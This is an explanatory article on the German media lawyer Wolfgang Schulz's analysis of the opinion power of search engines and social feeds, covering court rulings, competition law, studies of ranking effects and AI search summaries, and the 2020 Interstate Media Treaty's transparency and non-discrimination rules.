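# Wolfgang Schulz on opinion power and the regulation of search engines and social media feeds

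## Who Wolfgang Schulz is, and what German law means by opinion power

Wolfgang Schulz is a German media lawyer who directs the Leibniz Institute for Media Research (Hans-Bredow-Institut) in Hamburg. Since 2005 he has written, mostly with co-authors, about search engines, social media feeds and app stores. He calls these services information intermediaries, because they publish little of their own but select and sort what other people publish. He studies their opinion power (*Meinungsmacht*), meaning their ability to influence how individuals and the public form opinions, and what lawmakers should do about it. German law has long had rules against "prevailing" opinion power in private television, but that idea is hard to apply to search engines.

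Schulz studied law and journalism in Hamburg and has held a chair in media law and public law at the city's university since November 2011. The Hans-Bredow-Institut's *Prof. Dr. Wolfgang Schulz*, a profile page updated in September 2026, lists a second directorship, since 2012, at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin, and a seat on the German parliament's inquiry commission on the internet and digital society from 2010 to 2013. HIIG's *Wolfgang Schulz, Prof. Dr* adds a UNESCO chair on freedom of communication and information. In 2014 he and the law professor Winfried Kluth wrote a report for the German states on how media law should respond to the merging of broadcasting, press and internet. A joint commission of the federal government and the states then used the report as a basis for its work. In 2016 and 2017 he chaired the Council of Europe's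 expert committee on internet intermediaries, which drafted a recommendation that the Council's Committee of Ministers adopted in March 2018. The ministers used it to ask intermediaries to respect their users' human rights, to explain openly how they moderate and rank content, including by automated means, and to give people whose content they restrict an effective way to complain.

### The constitutional starting point

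Article 5 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, guarantees everyone the freedom to state opinions and to draw information from generally accessible sources. It also guarantees freedom of the press and of reporting by broadcasting and film. The Federal Constitutional Court holds that people need more than freedom from state censorship to form opinions freely, because the media also influence them. It sees the media as both a medium, which carries other people's views, and a factor, which shapes opinion through what it selects and how it presents it. Because that influence can become too strong, the Court requires legislatures to write broadcasting rules that secure diversity, within each broadcaster or across many, and that keep the state and any single private owner from taking control.

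The Court justifies this special treatment by broadcasting's reach, topicality and suggestive force. Broadcasting reaches a large part of the population at once and can report events as they happen, and its moving pictures with sound give viewers the impression of seeing for themselves.

All three are claims about facts, which can change. Schulz and Dankert (2016), in *Die Macht der Informationsintermediäre*, a study for the Friedrich Ebert Foundation, call the Court's approach functional because it ties the reading of the constitution to how people actually use media. They doubt that it can be applied to intermediaries unchanged. Schulz (2012) had already reported similar doubts about the yardstick itself in *Resümee*, his summary of a Hamburg symposium on media power. He noted that communication researchers were sceptical about a system centred on television, and wondered whether lawyers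 were right to measure every other medium by its likeness to television. He pointed to South Korea, which had adopted the German system of control and added a survey of how audiences rate the different media.

In its July 2018 judgment on the broadcasting fee, which pays for public broadcasting, the Constitutional Court described a danger that providers use algorithms to tailor content to users' interests and leanings, and so reinforce like-minded opinions. The Court reasoned that such services follow one-sided interests or a business model that depends on keeping users on the page, rather than aiming for diversity. It concluded that public broadcasting had become more important as a counterweight. The judgment strengthens the case for concern about intermediaries, but it does not say that legislatures must regulate search engines or feeds, and it does not provide a test for intermediaries'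 power.

### Prevailing opinion power and the television test

German law has a worked-out test for opinion power only for private television. The German states took the test from the older Interstate Broadcasting Treaty into the Interstate Media Treaty (*Medienstaatsvertrag*), which has governed broadcasting, platforms and intermediaries since 7 November 2020. If a company's channels average a 30 per cent audience share over a year, regulators presume that the company has prevailing opinion power. At 25 per cent they presume the same if the company also dominates a "media-relevant related market", or if its activities in television and on such markets together give it as much influence as a 30 per cent share would. A company with prevailing opinion power may not add channels. It must also sell holdings, reduce its position on the related markets or take steps to secure diversity, such as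 opening airtime to others.

This test hardly applies to a search engine, which has no viewers and therefore a television share of zero, even if, like Google in Germany in 2015, it handles about 95 per cent of searches. A search engine could be covered only through the related markets, and Schulz and Dankert examined the conditions for this under the old treaty. A regulator would first have to show that the search business is relevant to the media, which they think is usually possible because people rely on search to reach information. It would then have to show that the search market is related to nationwide private television. Lawyers disagree about that relation even for ordinary publications, and a search engine influences opinion in a structurally different way from a broadcaster. Finally, the clause covers only companies that run nationwide television themselves. A search company that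 bought a small channel would meet this last condition but still be far below an audience share of 25 per cent.

The courts have also been unwilling to extend the rule. In January 2014 the Federal Administrative Court ruled on the publisher Axel Springer's plan, by then long abandoned, to take over the television group ProSiebenSat.1. It held that the states had created a check on opinion power in television, not a general control of media concentration, and that the constitution did not require them to go further. Schulz and Dankert expect the test's use against intermediaries to most probably remain hypothetical.

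The KEK, the commission that examines media concentration in Germany, has been a little more open. In its view, a search engine, social network or news aggregator could count as active on a related market if it helps people find journalistic content. Lobigs and Neuberger quote this view in *Meinungsmacht im Internet und die Digitalstrategien von Medienunternehmen*, an expert report that the KEK commissioned and the regulators published in 2018. This reading would remove one obstacle, but the company would still need a large television business before the test could apply.

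### What the concept leaves unanswered

Regulators could rely on audience shares when most people watched a few channels and did little with them except watch. Schulz and Dankert argue that, for intermediaries, it is no longer clear what the law is trying to measure. They ask what kind of influence "opinion power" covers, what "opinion" means here, and whether some kinds of communication fall outside it. They also ask what makes power "prevailing", and whether there is a tipping point at which opinion formation stops being free. They answer none of these questions, and they say the term has hardly any theoretical foundation despite its central place in the law. Schulz returned to the term alone in a 2017 article, listed by HIIG, whose subtitle translates as "deconstruction of a key concept in media law".

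Their examples show why a share of searches cannot simply replace a share of viewers. Someone who types a newspaper's web address into the search box knows what should come up and would notice if it didn't. Someone who types "news today" has no such expectation and depends heavily on how the search engine selects and sorts results. A third person may only be checking which of two phrasings is more common. All three queries add equally to the search engine's market share, but only the request for news resembles watching the evening news on television.

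On the kind of influence they do make a start, with a scheme that Schulz had developed in 2011 with Dreyer and Hagemeier:

| Kind of influence | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, by publishing | A company produces content or adopts it as its own, and distributes it | A broadcaster airs its own news programme |
| Indirect, through content | A company leaves other people's content unaltered but changes the chance that users see it | An app store rejects a news app, or places it low in its rankings |
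| Indirect, through infrastructure | A company controls the technical route that content takes | A network operator slows down some of the traffic it carries |

Information intermediaries belong in the middle row. Within that row, Schulz and Dankert distinguish selection, which decides whether an item appears at all, from sorting, which decides how prominently it appears. Selection matters a great deal in an app store, which checks every app before admitting it. A general search engine indexes nearly everything it can reach unless a site's owner blocks it, so its influence comes mostly from sorting.

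Separating this influence from publishing matters legally because broadcasters are responsible for what they say, while intermediaries provide a service by treating items unequally. A search engine that ranked every page alike would be useless, so unequal treatment cannot in itself be an abuse, and neutrality cannot be the standard. Schulz and Dankert also say that nobody has yet found objective criteria for the abuse of communicative power by intermediaries, which explains why their proposals focus on what a company promises its users.

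### Opinion power and market power

Much of the political debate has avoided the difficulty by discussing market share instead, on the reasoning that Google is big and therefore powerful, and that competition law already deals with powerful companies. Schulz and Dankert accept that market power can be a sign of opinion power and is much easier to measure. They also accept that a competition authority may protect diversity when it blocks a merger. But market power can be a misleading sign. A political magazine with few buyers may influence public opinion more than a gossip magazine with many, because other media quote it.

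Competition law protects markets, competitors and consumers, while media law protects the process of communication. In Germany, the two also come from different legislatures. The federal parliament makes competition law but has no power to pass rules whose main purpose is free opinion formation, so it could not add a chapter on search rankings to the competition act. At the 2012 symposium, Schulz had said that competition law supports the control of media power but was not designed for it.

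On 8 September 2015, the Federal Cartel Office, Germany's national competition authority, decided a dispute between Google and German press publishers. The publishers had gained a new right to charge for excerpts from their articles. Google responded by showing only the headline and link for publishers that would not let it use the excerpts. The Office concluded that this was very probably not an abuse of market power.

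The Office had trouble even defining the market. A search engine deals with users, advertisers and the websites it lists, but only the advertisers pay money. Users provide data, which may or may not count as payment. The Office left open whether Google and the listed websites trade with each other. It estimated that Google handled about 90 per cent of German searches and saw strong signs that the company had a powerful position, but it did not need to decide whether it had one.

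The reasoning on abuse matters more for opinion power. The Office said that compiling, ordering and presenting results is the core of a search engine's product, so an authority that prescribed the criteria in detail would end up designing the product itself. Apart from a few special cases, the Office therefore thought it could find abuse only where nobody could explain the conduct as an attempt to improve the service, make it cheaper or obey the law. Its examples were measures that only harm someone or that make sense only as punishment.

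Under this standard, competition law can catch a dominant search engine that removes a news site from its results for no intelligible business reason. The site's owner would notice quickly and could prove it. A lower ranking is harder to challenge. If the same site slides from the first page of results to the third, the company can nearly always point to relevance, and an outsider can hardly show otherwise. Political bias that harms no competitor may not be a competition problem at all. Legal writers have also considered whether Google is an "essential facility", like a harbour that its owner must open to rival shipping lines. Most reject the comparison, because websites can reach readers by other routes and other search engines exist.

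In 2021 the federal parliament strengthened the competition act with a new section that allows the Cartel Office to forbid the largest digital companies from favouring their own services in rankings. This makes it easier to protect a rival shopping site or map service, but does little to protect a political viewpoint that a feed demotes.

### A bolder account of power on the internet

Lobigs and Neuberger are more willing than Schulz and Dankert to say who has opinion power. In 2010, Lobigs and Neuberger credited the established German media companies with an outstanding and largely exclusive influence on opinion online. In 2018 they revised this view, finding that power had shifted substantially towards the large intermediaries and towards political actors who reach the public without going through journalists, although they could not quantify the shift.

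Schulz and Dankert hold back from defining opinion power. Neuberger, a communication scholar who wrote the part on the subject, defines it as the ability to achieve intended effects on citizens' political attitudes and actions and on public opinion. He argues that a lasting, structural capacity is enough for the law, without proof that the holder has used it or even wants to. An intermediary can have this capacity because it can tilt its own results and because publishers depend on it for visitors. Outsiders such as political campaigners can also exploit the service and then hold part of the power, so he speaks of shared power and shared responsibility.

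This helps identify which influence and which opinions should concern the law, but not when power prevails. Neuberger lists factors to weigh, including political relevance, use, trust and techniques of persuasion, but he does not believe a simple formula can combine them and recommends judging case by case. Another difficulty is that the definition requires intended effects, yet he describes platform operators who seek attention and accept damage to opinion formation as a side effect. On a strict reading, such an operator's feed could do serious harm without the operator exercising opinion power.

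Schulz says the thesis that power has moved rests on partly speculative assumptions, and he notes that researchers have found it hard to confirm the "filter bubble", the narrowing of a user's view through personalised selection. The filter bubble is very close to the danger the Constitutional Court described in the same year. He adds that television's special suggestive force was also a speculative thesis. He advises that regulators should not intervene on mere suspicion, but should act before great opinion power forms, because it is difficult to remove afterwards.

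Schulz and Dankert claim less, presenting their study as a map of the arguments. They draw no binding conclusions from the constitution and call manipulation by intermediaries at least theoretically possible. But Schulz told the 2012 symposium that lawmakers cannot put off regulation until communication researchers have well-established results, and that law and politics both have room for judgment for this reason. His view on timing is close to that of Lobigs and Neuberger. Unlike them, he and Dankert would not make a rule depend on proving how much opinion power a company has. They looked instead for something a regulator could check, namely whether a company keeps to the ranking goals it has publicly declared.

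## What studies show about the influence of search engines and feeds

Schulz and Dankert argue that the influence of a search engine or feed depends on what people use it for as well as on its ranking algorithm. Their example is the "right to be forgotten", which lets people demand that a search engine drop certain results for their name. The European Court of Justice recognised this right in 2014 because a search for a name can combine scattered facts into a profile of a person. Schulz and Dankert point out that the algorithm creates this problem only because people now routinely look up job applicants and business partners online. They say that hardly anyone had yet studied how a service and its use affect each other. The studies they cite each cover only part of the question.

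### Why vague searches require more trust

Schulz and Dankert arrange searches on a scale by how precisely users know what they want, from a newspaper's web address to "news today". They argue that the vaguer the need, the more users must trust that the search engine ranks results by relevance to them. They explain the reasoning only for the two ends of the scale, and the table extends it to the searches in between.

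| Search | What the user has already settled | Could the user notice a bad result? |
|---|---|---|
| "spiegel.de" | The website | Yes, at once, if the magazine's homepage does not come up |
| "wahlergebnisse bundestagswahl 2013" (results of the 2013 federal election) | The facts | Usually, by comparing the figures with the official count |
| "kommentare zur bundestagswahl 2013" (commentaries on that election) | The type of text | Partly: a plain news report would stand out, but a missing commentary would not |
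| "politische positionen der parteien" (political positions of the parties) | The subject | Rarely: a missing major party might stand out, but a slanted order would not |
| "neuigkeiten heute" (news today) | Only that it should be news | Hardly ever, because the user has no particular result in mind |

Users who want a range of views rather than a fact thus lose most of their ability to check the results, and many political searches are of this kind. Schulz and Dankert base their scale on argument. They did not test whether people trust the results more when they search more vaguely, and they give no figures for how common each kind of search is.

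### How much people rely on intermediaries

In 2011 Uwe Hasebrink and Jan-Hinrik Schmidt, researchers at Schulz's institute, asked 1,007 people aged 14 and over in Germany which sources they used to form opinions. For political topics, 6.8 per cent named google.de and 1.9 per cent facebook.com. Among those under 30, the shares were 10.6 and 7.5 per cent. Carsten Brosda, the Hamburg official who wrote the foreword to Schulz and Dankert's study, stresses that Google came second among all sources. A small share was enough for second place because the answers were spread over so many sources.

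A survey like this records what people remember and consider important. Someone who finds a newspaper article through Google may name Google, the newspaper or both. The answers also cannot show whether the order of the search results changed anyone's mind.

Schulz and Dankert used traffic estimates from the analytics company SimilarWeb for the three months to 8 December 2015. The news site focus.de received 34 per cent of its visits through search and 12 per cent through social networks. For bild.de, the site of Germany's largest tabloid, the shares were 13 and 5 per cent, and 72 per cent of visits came directly. Publishers therefore differed in how much they depended on intermediaries. But the figures do not distinguish between visits from people who typed "focus.de" into a search engine, which leaves it little room for influence, and visits from people who were searching for any news at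 all.

Newer surveys show more reliance on online sources. The media concentration commission KEK covered 2021 to 2024 in its latest report. Its chairman, Gounalakis (2025), writes in *Social Media, KI & Co* that the internet is now adults' main route to news in Germany and has the greatest weight in opinion formation. People aged 14 to 29 spend almost three times as much time on social media videos as on scheduled television. These findings strengthen the 2016 claim that intermediaries are increasingly important, but less than it first appears, because "the internet" also includes publishers' own websites and apps, which people can open without an intermediary.

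Many people also come across news without looking for it. Hölig, Behre and colleagues (2026) found in *Reuters Institute Digital News Report 2026* that 90 per cent of adult internet users in Germany encounter news several times a week, on television, on radio, in print or online. Yet 72 per cent say they at least occasionally avoid it. When such a person sees a news item in a feed, the company's ranking has selected it without even a vague query from them. The survey does not show how often this happens.

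### What search engines put on the first page

Most users never look past the first page of results, and many stop at the first three results. Magin, Steiner and colleagues therefore examined only first pages in *Suchmaschinen auf dem Prüfstand* (2015). On 9 July 2013 they ran six searches at the same time on Google, Bing, Ask, Lycos and Ixquick, on subjects such as the minimum wage, organ donation and same-sex marriage. They deleted cookies, switched off Google's personalisation and coded 312 results.

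They scored each search engine from 0 to 1 on four measures. Usability covered highlighted search terms, freedom from advertising and helpful search suggestions. Relevance measured how well a result matched the query. Diversity measured how evenly the results were spread across types of source, such as news media, public bodies, blogs and Wikipedia. Timeliness depended on the date shown with a result, and a result without a date scored zero. For the overall score, they averaged usability, diversity and timeliness and multiplied the average by relevance, so that a search engine with irrelevant results could not do well.

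Google scored highest, at 0.56, compared with 0.41 for Bing and 0.31 for Lycos, which came last. All five search engines returned highly relevant results, scoring between 0.87 and 0.96. Google scored lowest only on diversity, at 0.63, compared with 0.79 for Ask. Established media websites made up 53 per cent of Google's results and 37 per cent of results across all five search engines. Of the 95 results from print media, 21 led to Spiegel Online.

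Magin and colleagues hesitate to call this a fault, since established media may offer better and more varied content than the sites they displace. They measured types of source and did not analyse the pages behind the links, so their findings do not show how varied the opinions were. They also could not test for filter bubbles, because they had switched off personalisation. They used only six searches, and note that specialists in search testing now use at least 50. The study shows that a search engine's sorting gives some kinds of source more prominence than others, but it offers no evidence of political bias.

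The same article reports a representative May 2013 survey of 1,012 German internet users. For 85 per cent, it was very important that a search engine quickly deliver the information they need. Only 39 per cent considered it very important that a search engine explain how it orders results.

### Do users know that a feed is filtered?

Schulz and Dankert cite a 2015 experiment by Motahhare Eslami and colleagues, who built an unfiltered version of the Facebook feed and showed it to 40 users beside the normal one. Twenty-five of them (62.5 per cent) had not known that Facebook filtered their feed and had assumed that they saw everything their contacts shared. The group was too small to represent all Facebook users, and the result does not show whether the filtering affected anyone's political views.

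Young people in Germany now seem more aware that algorithms select what they see. *Zwischen Wertschätzung und Widerstand* (Alatassi, Hölig and Kessling, 2025) reports on group discussions with 31 TikTok users aged 16 to 24 in three large cities. Participants were well aware of the app's recommendations, but knew little about the data behind them and mostly influenced their feeds without meaning to. This weakens the older view that users don't notice the algorithm, although the comparison is rough because TikTok openly recommends videos by strangers, while Facebook users in 2015 expected posts from friends. Users can also know that a company selects the videos without knowing which ones it has left out.

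### Experiments with rankings and feeds

*The search engine manipulation effect* (2015), by Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson, reports five experiments, with 4,556 participants in total, on whether the order of search results changes opinions. Undecided voters used a search engine on which the researchers had moved results favourable to one candidate to the top. Compared with a control group, preferences shifted by about 20 per cent towards that candidate, and the researchers could disguise the bias so that participants did not notice it. The percentage is relative to initial support, so if 50 out of 100 people preferred a candidate beforehand, a 20 per cent shift would raise the number to 60.

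The random assignment makes it credible that the ranking caused the shift, but the experiments do not show that a real search engine could move an election by as much. Participants used a search engine made for the experiment and stated their preference soon afterwards. In most of the experiments, they judged candidates they knew little about in a foreign election. Only one used a current campaign, India's in 2014. Voters in a real campaign also hear from parties, friends and news media, and have weeks to change their minds again. The researchers did not measure actual votes or show that Google had ever manipulated its results in this way.

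Schulz and Dankert write in their interim conclusion that intermediaries can influence political opinion, sometimes considerably. Their more cautious statement that manipulation is theoretically possible fits the evidence better.

Later researchers changed people's own feeds, with mixed results. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). These users spent less time on the services and saw different content, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not change measurably.

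Two newer experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of about 1,250 people for ten days during the 2024 US campaign. Showing participants more or fewer hostile political posts changed their feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale.

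Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned almost 5,000 US users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed moved towards conservative positions on several issues. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. According to the researchers, this is because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after turning it off.

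These experiments strengthen the 2016 claim in one respect, by showing that sorting can change political attitudes on a real service. They also support Schulz's view that influence is hard to undo. But the null result on Facebook and Instagram and the two-point change on X give no reason to expect large shifts whenever a company alters its ranking. All three experiments took place in the United States, which has two dominant parties, and tested feeds, not search engines. It is still unknown whether a biased search ranking would change the outcome of a German election.

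### From lists of links to AI answers

The 2016 studies examined search engines that sent users to other websites. Google and Bing now often place an AI-written summary above the links, and chatbots such as ChatGPT can replace the search altogether. Media Perspektiven's *KI-Tools werden zunehmend genutzt, ihnen wird aber nicht uneingeschränkt vertraut* (2026) reports that 59 per cent of people aged 14 and over in Germany use AI tools privately at least occasionally, according to the latest ARD/ZDF media study, clearly more than a year earlier.

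Heßler (2026), in *KI-generierte Antworten bei der Informationssuche*, looked specifically at searches for information. In October 2025 the public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk, where she is a researcher, surveyed 1,200 people aged 16 to 69 online. Of these, 82 per cent had used AI tools or AI summaries to find information, and 41 per cent used the summaries at least once a week. Weekly use was 60 per cent among those under 30 and 23 per cent among those 50 and over. Her overall figure is higher partly because it includes search summaries and leaves out people over 69.

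AI answers change both ends of the scale of information needs, from precise questions to vague ones. A user who searched for election results used to open a page and could see who had published the figures. Now the figures may appear in the summary, and unless the user opens the sources, they have to trust the company that provides it, even for a precise question. A user with a vague question no longer sees a list of results that might disagree. *Zwischen Suchmaschine und Gesprächspartner* (2026), a study by Medienanstalt NRW, the media regulator of North Rhine-Westphalia, describes the change as a move to a single synthesised answer. The wording of a question strongly affects that answer, but Medienanstalt NRW points out that researchers have tested chatbots almost entirely with idealised questions rather than those people really ask.

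Users are fairly trusting of AI summaries. In Heßler's survey, 57 per cent of all respondents trusted them, compared with 72 per cent for the websites and apps of public broadcasters. About seven in ten people who used the summaries rated their accuracy as good. Heßler contrasts this with a European Broadcasting Union test of AI assistants, in which 45 per cent of news answers had at least one significant error and 31 per cent had serious problems with sources. The test covered assistants rather than search summaries, and the models have changed since, but the gap still suggests that many users do not notice errors. According to Bitkom, the German digital industry association, only 57 per cent check AI answers before using them.

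People also seem to overestimate how often they open the sources. Only about a fifth of those Heßler asked said they clicked on links in AI summaries occasionally or never. The Pew Research Center's 2025 study, which Lewandowski (2026) cites, used the browsing records of 900 US adults. When a result page had a summary, they clicked on a link inside it in 1 per cent of visits and on an ordinary result in 8 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for ordinary results when there was no summary. Some of that difference may come from the questions themselves, since Google shows summaries more often for questions that a short text can answer.

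Publishers therefore risk losing visitors from search engines. In his report for the state media authorities, *Integration von KI-Anwendungen in Suchmaschinen und ihre Auswirkungen auf die Meinungsvielfalt*, Lewandowski (2025) found studies reporting losses of 18 to more than 50 per cent. In 2015 such a loss would have hurt focus.de far more than bild.de. Lewandowski thinks an AI answer may show a user more viewpoints than a quick look at a few links, because it can combine several sources. Over time, though, publishers may no longer be able to pay for varied, high-quality content. AI companies could then draw more on text from parties, PR agencies, associations and businesses, which can afford to give it away.

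## From Schulz's proposals to the Interstate Media Treaty of 2020

Schulz studied rules for search engines long before he and Dankert proposed the declaration duty. In 2005 he, Thorsten Held and Arne Laudien examined the subject for North Rhine-Westphalia's media regulator, the Landesanstalt für Medien NRW. They summarised their results for the press in the regulator's *Suchmaschinen als Gatekeeper in der öffentlichen Kommunikation*. At that time, more than 75 per cent of the page visits that came through search engines started at Google. Competition law required a dominant search engine to treat sites equally when it sold advertising links or places in its index, but not when it compiled and ranked its ordinary results. Labelling rules required a search engine to disclose that a commercial site had paid for its position, but not that a political or religious group had done so.

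Schulz, Held and Laudien thought legislatures had a duty to examine whether Germany needed a new law, but they did not conclude that it did. They listed options: more transparency, labels for search engines, complaint systems, professional standards and codes of conduct, and support for competitors. Schulz and Dankert later combined several of these into one scheme, which starts from how a search engine handles a query.

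### From query to results

Schulz and Dankert adapted a model by the communication researcher Michael Latzer and colleagues. Before anyone types a query, managers set programming maxims, which are goals in ordinary language. One might be that a page counts as relevant if other websites recommend it. Engineers turn the maxims into code, and a query then goes through these steps:

1. The search engine starts from its index, the record of all the pages it has collected.
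2. A selection algorithm picks out the pages that have some connection with the search terms. This leaves a smaller set, still unsorted.
3. A sorting algorithm ranks the smaller set by relevance. The system may filter and rank more than once.
4. The user sees the ranked list.
5. What the user does with the list can feed back into the system and change later results, or even the index.

The real process is far more complicated. Google used more than 200 signals of relevance in 2016. Schulz and Dankert think engineers could hardly adjust the general rules to make three chosen pages appear in a chosen order for "Bundestagswahl" (federal election), because so many parts interact. To get that result, a company would have to override the system by changing data by hand or giving certain pages a special rule.

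A company can also influence rankings more subtly, by changing a maxim or the data so that some kinds of content are more likely to rise. If managers decide that long-established sites are more reliable, old newspapers will tend to rise and new ones to fall, although the code contains no rule about either. Even the company could not predict every result, and an outsider might see only a sensible improvement.

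### Why neutrality and open code do not help

Ranking means treating pages unequally, so Schulz and Dankert reject neutrality as a legal standard. They note that lawyers who call for "search engine neutrality" tend to mean only that nobody should interfere unlawfully, which leaves open what is unlawful. The constitution may protect an intermediary that favours a particular view, as it protects a newspaper with a political line.

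Heiko Maas, then federal justice minister, had suggested that Google disclose its algorithm. A ranking can be biased without an explicit instruction to discriminate, but Schulz and Dankert suspect that people who want disclosure imagine such an instruction in the code. If the developers cannot steer the system to an exact result, outsiders are unlikely to find a political tendency by reading the code. Website owners would study it closely, and the sites that adapted to it best might take the top places. Disclosure would also expose trade secrets at the core of Google's business, which the Cartel Office had also been unwilling to redesign.

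Schulz and Dankert therefore start from what a company leads its users to expect. Their example is a creationist search engine that leaves out all results from evolutionary biology. They do not object to it if its users know about the slant. The same filter would be wrong in a search engine that presents itself as a plain tool for finding information, because its users rely on it to select results that fit their needs, not the owner's beliefs.

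Schulz and Dankert also consider whether search engines should be judged, as researchers judge journalism, partly by what people need to know as citizens. People who open a newspaper accept that they will come across things they weren't looking for. Schulz and Dankert doubt that this expectation carries over to a typical search, and they think Magin and colleagues, who scored search engines partly on diversity, were a little hasty in assuming that it does. They think citizens may well expect more from a search engine than an answer to their immediate question, but they know of no coherent concept for this broader expectation.

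The lawyers Dörr and Natt had objected in 2014 that users must trust search results blindly because they usually cannot check the quality. Schulz and Dankert reply that users do have expectations, even if they seldom spell them out, and point to a journalist's account of giving up Google. They add that researchers can measure quality, as Magin and colleagues did. Disappointed users will go elsewhere, so market pressure normally makes companies meet users' expectations, although network effects and the effort of switching can weaken it.

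The reply works for precise searches but not for vague ones like "news today". Researchers can compare search engines in a study, but that doesn't help someone reading a single list of results. Schulz and Dankert in effect accept this, since they would apply any legal protection where users' expectations are vague.

### The declaration duty and its safeguards

An intermediary above a certain size would have to declare its maxims publicly. The law could set the threshold by market share, number of users or specialisation in news. A company with a political or religious leaning would have to say so. A company that claims to have none could commit itself to the following:

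- It does not use special rules to override the ranking.
- It does not change the data behind the ranking by hand.
- It does not sell better positions unless it labels them clearly.
- Its maxims follow users' interests and neither favour nor disadvantage political, religious or philosophical opinions.

The company could depart from the first two commitments if the law or an authority required it, or if this was necessary to keep the system running properly. It would have to announce changes to its declaration, but Schulz and Dankert see no need for it to publish its ranking criteria.

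Schulz and Dankert propose that an officer inside the company check whether engineers follow the maxims, because outsiders can hardly do so. The model is the data protection officer, whom German law already required in many companies. The officer would keep business secrets but take no instructions from management, and the law could make the officer harder to dismiss. Other lawyers had suggested committees that represent different points of view. Schulz and Dankert think these would make sense if intermediaries were bound to a goal of diversity, but they prefer an officer because nobody has yet worked out such a goal convincingly.

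Researchers could monitor services from outside. They can use reverse engineering to partly reconstruct how a ranking changes, especially when a company has overridden its normal process. They can also carry out audits, a method from research on discrimination. In one type of audit, researchers send employers two invented job applications with equal qualifications but names that suggest different origins, and compare the replies. Similar tests of an algorithm may break a service's terms of use or even criminal law on access to data, so Schulz and Dankert recommend checking whether researchers need a legal exemption.

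They also propose a complaints system for companies whose market power suggests opinion power as well. Its early stages would clear up common misunderstandings about how rankings are produced, so that unfounded complaints do not overwhelm the system. The company would examine the remaining complaints individually and would have to explain itself if there were good grounds to suspect discrimination.

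Schulz and Dankert consider a stronger rule for app stores. A store might have to admit journalistic apps if many people used it as their main route to such apps. EU law set similar conditions for making cable networks carry particular channels. Schulz and Dankert are not sure that any app store meets such conditions, since people can also easily reach the news through a phone's browser, and nobody had collected the data. They add that the law could at least make stores publish their admission criteria.

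Legislatures could write the whole scheme into law. They could also choose regulated self-regulation, requiring companies to set up the scheme but leaving the details to them or their associations. Companies could also act without a law, as leading search engines had done in 2004 with a code of conduct that dealt mainly with consumer and youth protection.

A precise declaration is easier to check. An officer with access to the system could check a promise not to override the ranking by hand, but almost any ranking would satisfy a promise to serve users' interests. Schulz and Dankert do not set a penalty, and say only that a declaration could be the basis for further measures if a company arbitrarily treated some parties better than others.

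### What the treaty requires

The German states signed the Interstate Media Treaty in April 2020. *Medienstaatsvertrag (MStV)* (2024), the text as amended up to that year, covers media intermediaries wherever the company is based, if they address users in Germany or earn a significant part of their revenue there. A media intermediary is an online service that aggregates, selects and presents content, including other people's journalism, without combining it into one overall offering. A paper of the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, the city-state's parliament, gives search engines, social networks and news aggregators as examples. It classes the television streaming service Zattoo as a platform instead, because Zattoo offers a closed selection.

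The treaty exempts intermediaries from most of the duties if they average fewer than one million users a month in Germany over six months. Bitkom (2021) quotes this clause in its comments on the regulators' detailed rules. Exempt services must still give regulators documents on request.

Under the transparency rules in Section 93, an intermediary must publish the criteria that decide whether content is admitted to the service and remains there. It must also publish the central criteria by which it aggregates, selects and presents content, including their weighting, and explain how its algorithms work. All this information must be in plain language. The intermediary must announce changes promptly, and a service that specialises in a subject must make this clear. In their implementing rules, which the Bavarian authority BLM has published, the state media authorities say the purpose is to let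 people use an intermediary knowing how it handles journalistic content.

Section 94 (*Diskriminierungsfreiheit*, freedom from discrimination) protects journalistic offerings whose visibility depends particularly heavily on the intermediary. An intermediary discriminates if it systematically departs from its published criteria for or against a particular offering without objective justification, or if the criteria themselves systematically and unfairly hinder offerings, directly or indirectly. Only the affected provider of journalistic content can bring a violation before the regulator, but the regulator may act on its own initiative in obvious cases.

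### One news site, lifted by hand

Suppose a search engine with several million German users has stated publicly that it ranks news by relevance, date and links from other sites, and that it never overrides the ranking by hand. An employee then secretly adds a rule that puts one news site among the first three results for political searches, and leaves the rule in place for months.

| Question | Schulz and Dankert's proposal | Interstate Media Treaty |
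|---|---|---|
| Does the secret rule break the law or the promise? | Yes, it breaks the declaration | Yes, if the search engine's influence on visibility is high enough and there is no objective justification |
| Who could find it? | The officer inside the company, or researchers through an audit | The regulator, through documents it demands |
| Who may complain? | They do not restrict complaints to any group | Only an affected provider of journalistic content |
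| What if the company openly declares the preference? | It may keep it, because users can take it into account | The regulator can still examine whether it unfairly hinders other sites |
| What if the rule favours a campaign group's site with no journalism? | It breaks the declaration in the same way | Section 94 does not protect rivals that offer no journalism either |

Both schemes hold a company to its own published statement and require it to announce changes. But the treaty requires more disclosure than Schulz and Dankert thought useful, including the main ranking criteria and their weight. It also lets a regulator judge the criteria themselves, which Schulz and Dankert avoid.

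The hand-made rule would probably be harder to expose under the treaty. The favoured site has no reason to complain. Its rivals lose positions and could argue that they are affected, but first they would have to notice. A reader can alert the regulator, but the regulator may act on its own only if the violation is obvious, which is seldom the case with a secret rule. The Landesanstalt für Medien NRW (2025) asked the states to add investigative powers for regulators to the treaty, along with a duty for intermediaries to help establish the facts, so that regulators could enforce section 94 over the long term.

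Despite the similarities, the 2016 study may not have shaped the treaty. The joint commission drew on Schulz's 2014 report with Kluth, but Brosda wrote in his foreword to the 2016 study that a working group of the commission had been discussing transparency and discrimination by intermediaries since early 2015. In his account, intermediaries should either state openly their usually unspoken promise to rank by relevance to the user or make departures from it visible. The people preparing the reform were therefore already discussing the basic idea of the declaration duty.

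### What Schulz and Dreyer thought of the draft

The states published a draft of the treaty for consultation in 2018. In *Stellungnahme zum Diskussionsentwurf eines Medienstaatsvertrags der Länder* (2018), Schulz and Stephan Dreyer, a colleague at the Hamburg institute, welcomed the decision to bring intermediaries into media law. They supported the transparency rules in principle, and the duty to name a representative in Germany to receive official letters. They understood why the states wanted to spare small services, but saw no evidence for the threshold of one million users. A service specialising in content with a particular political slant might influence opinion more with just under a million users than a general search engine with just over a million. They suggested discussing market share as an alternative.

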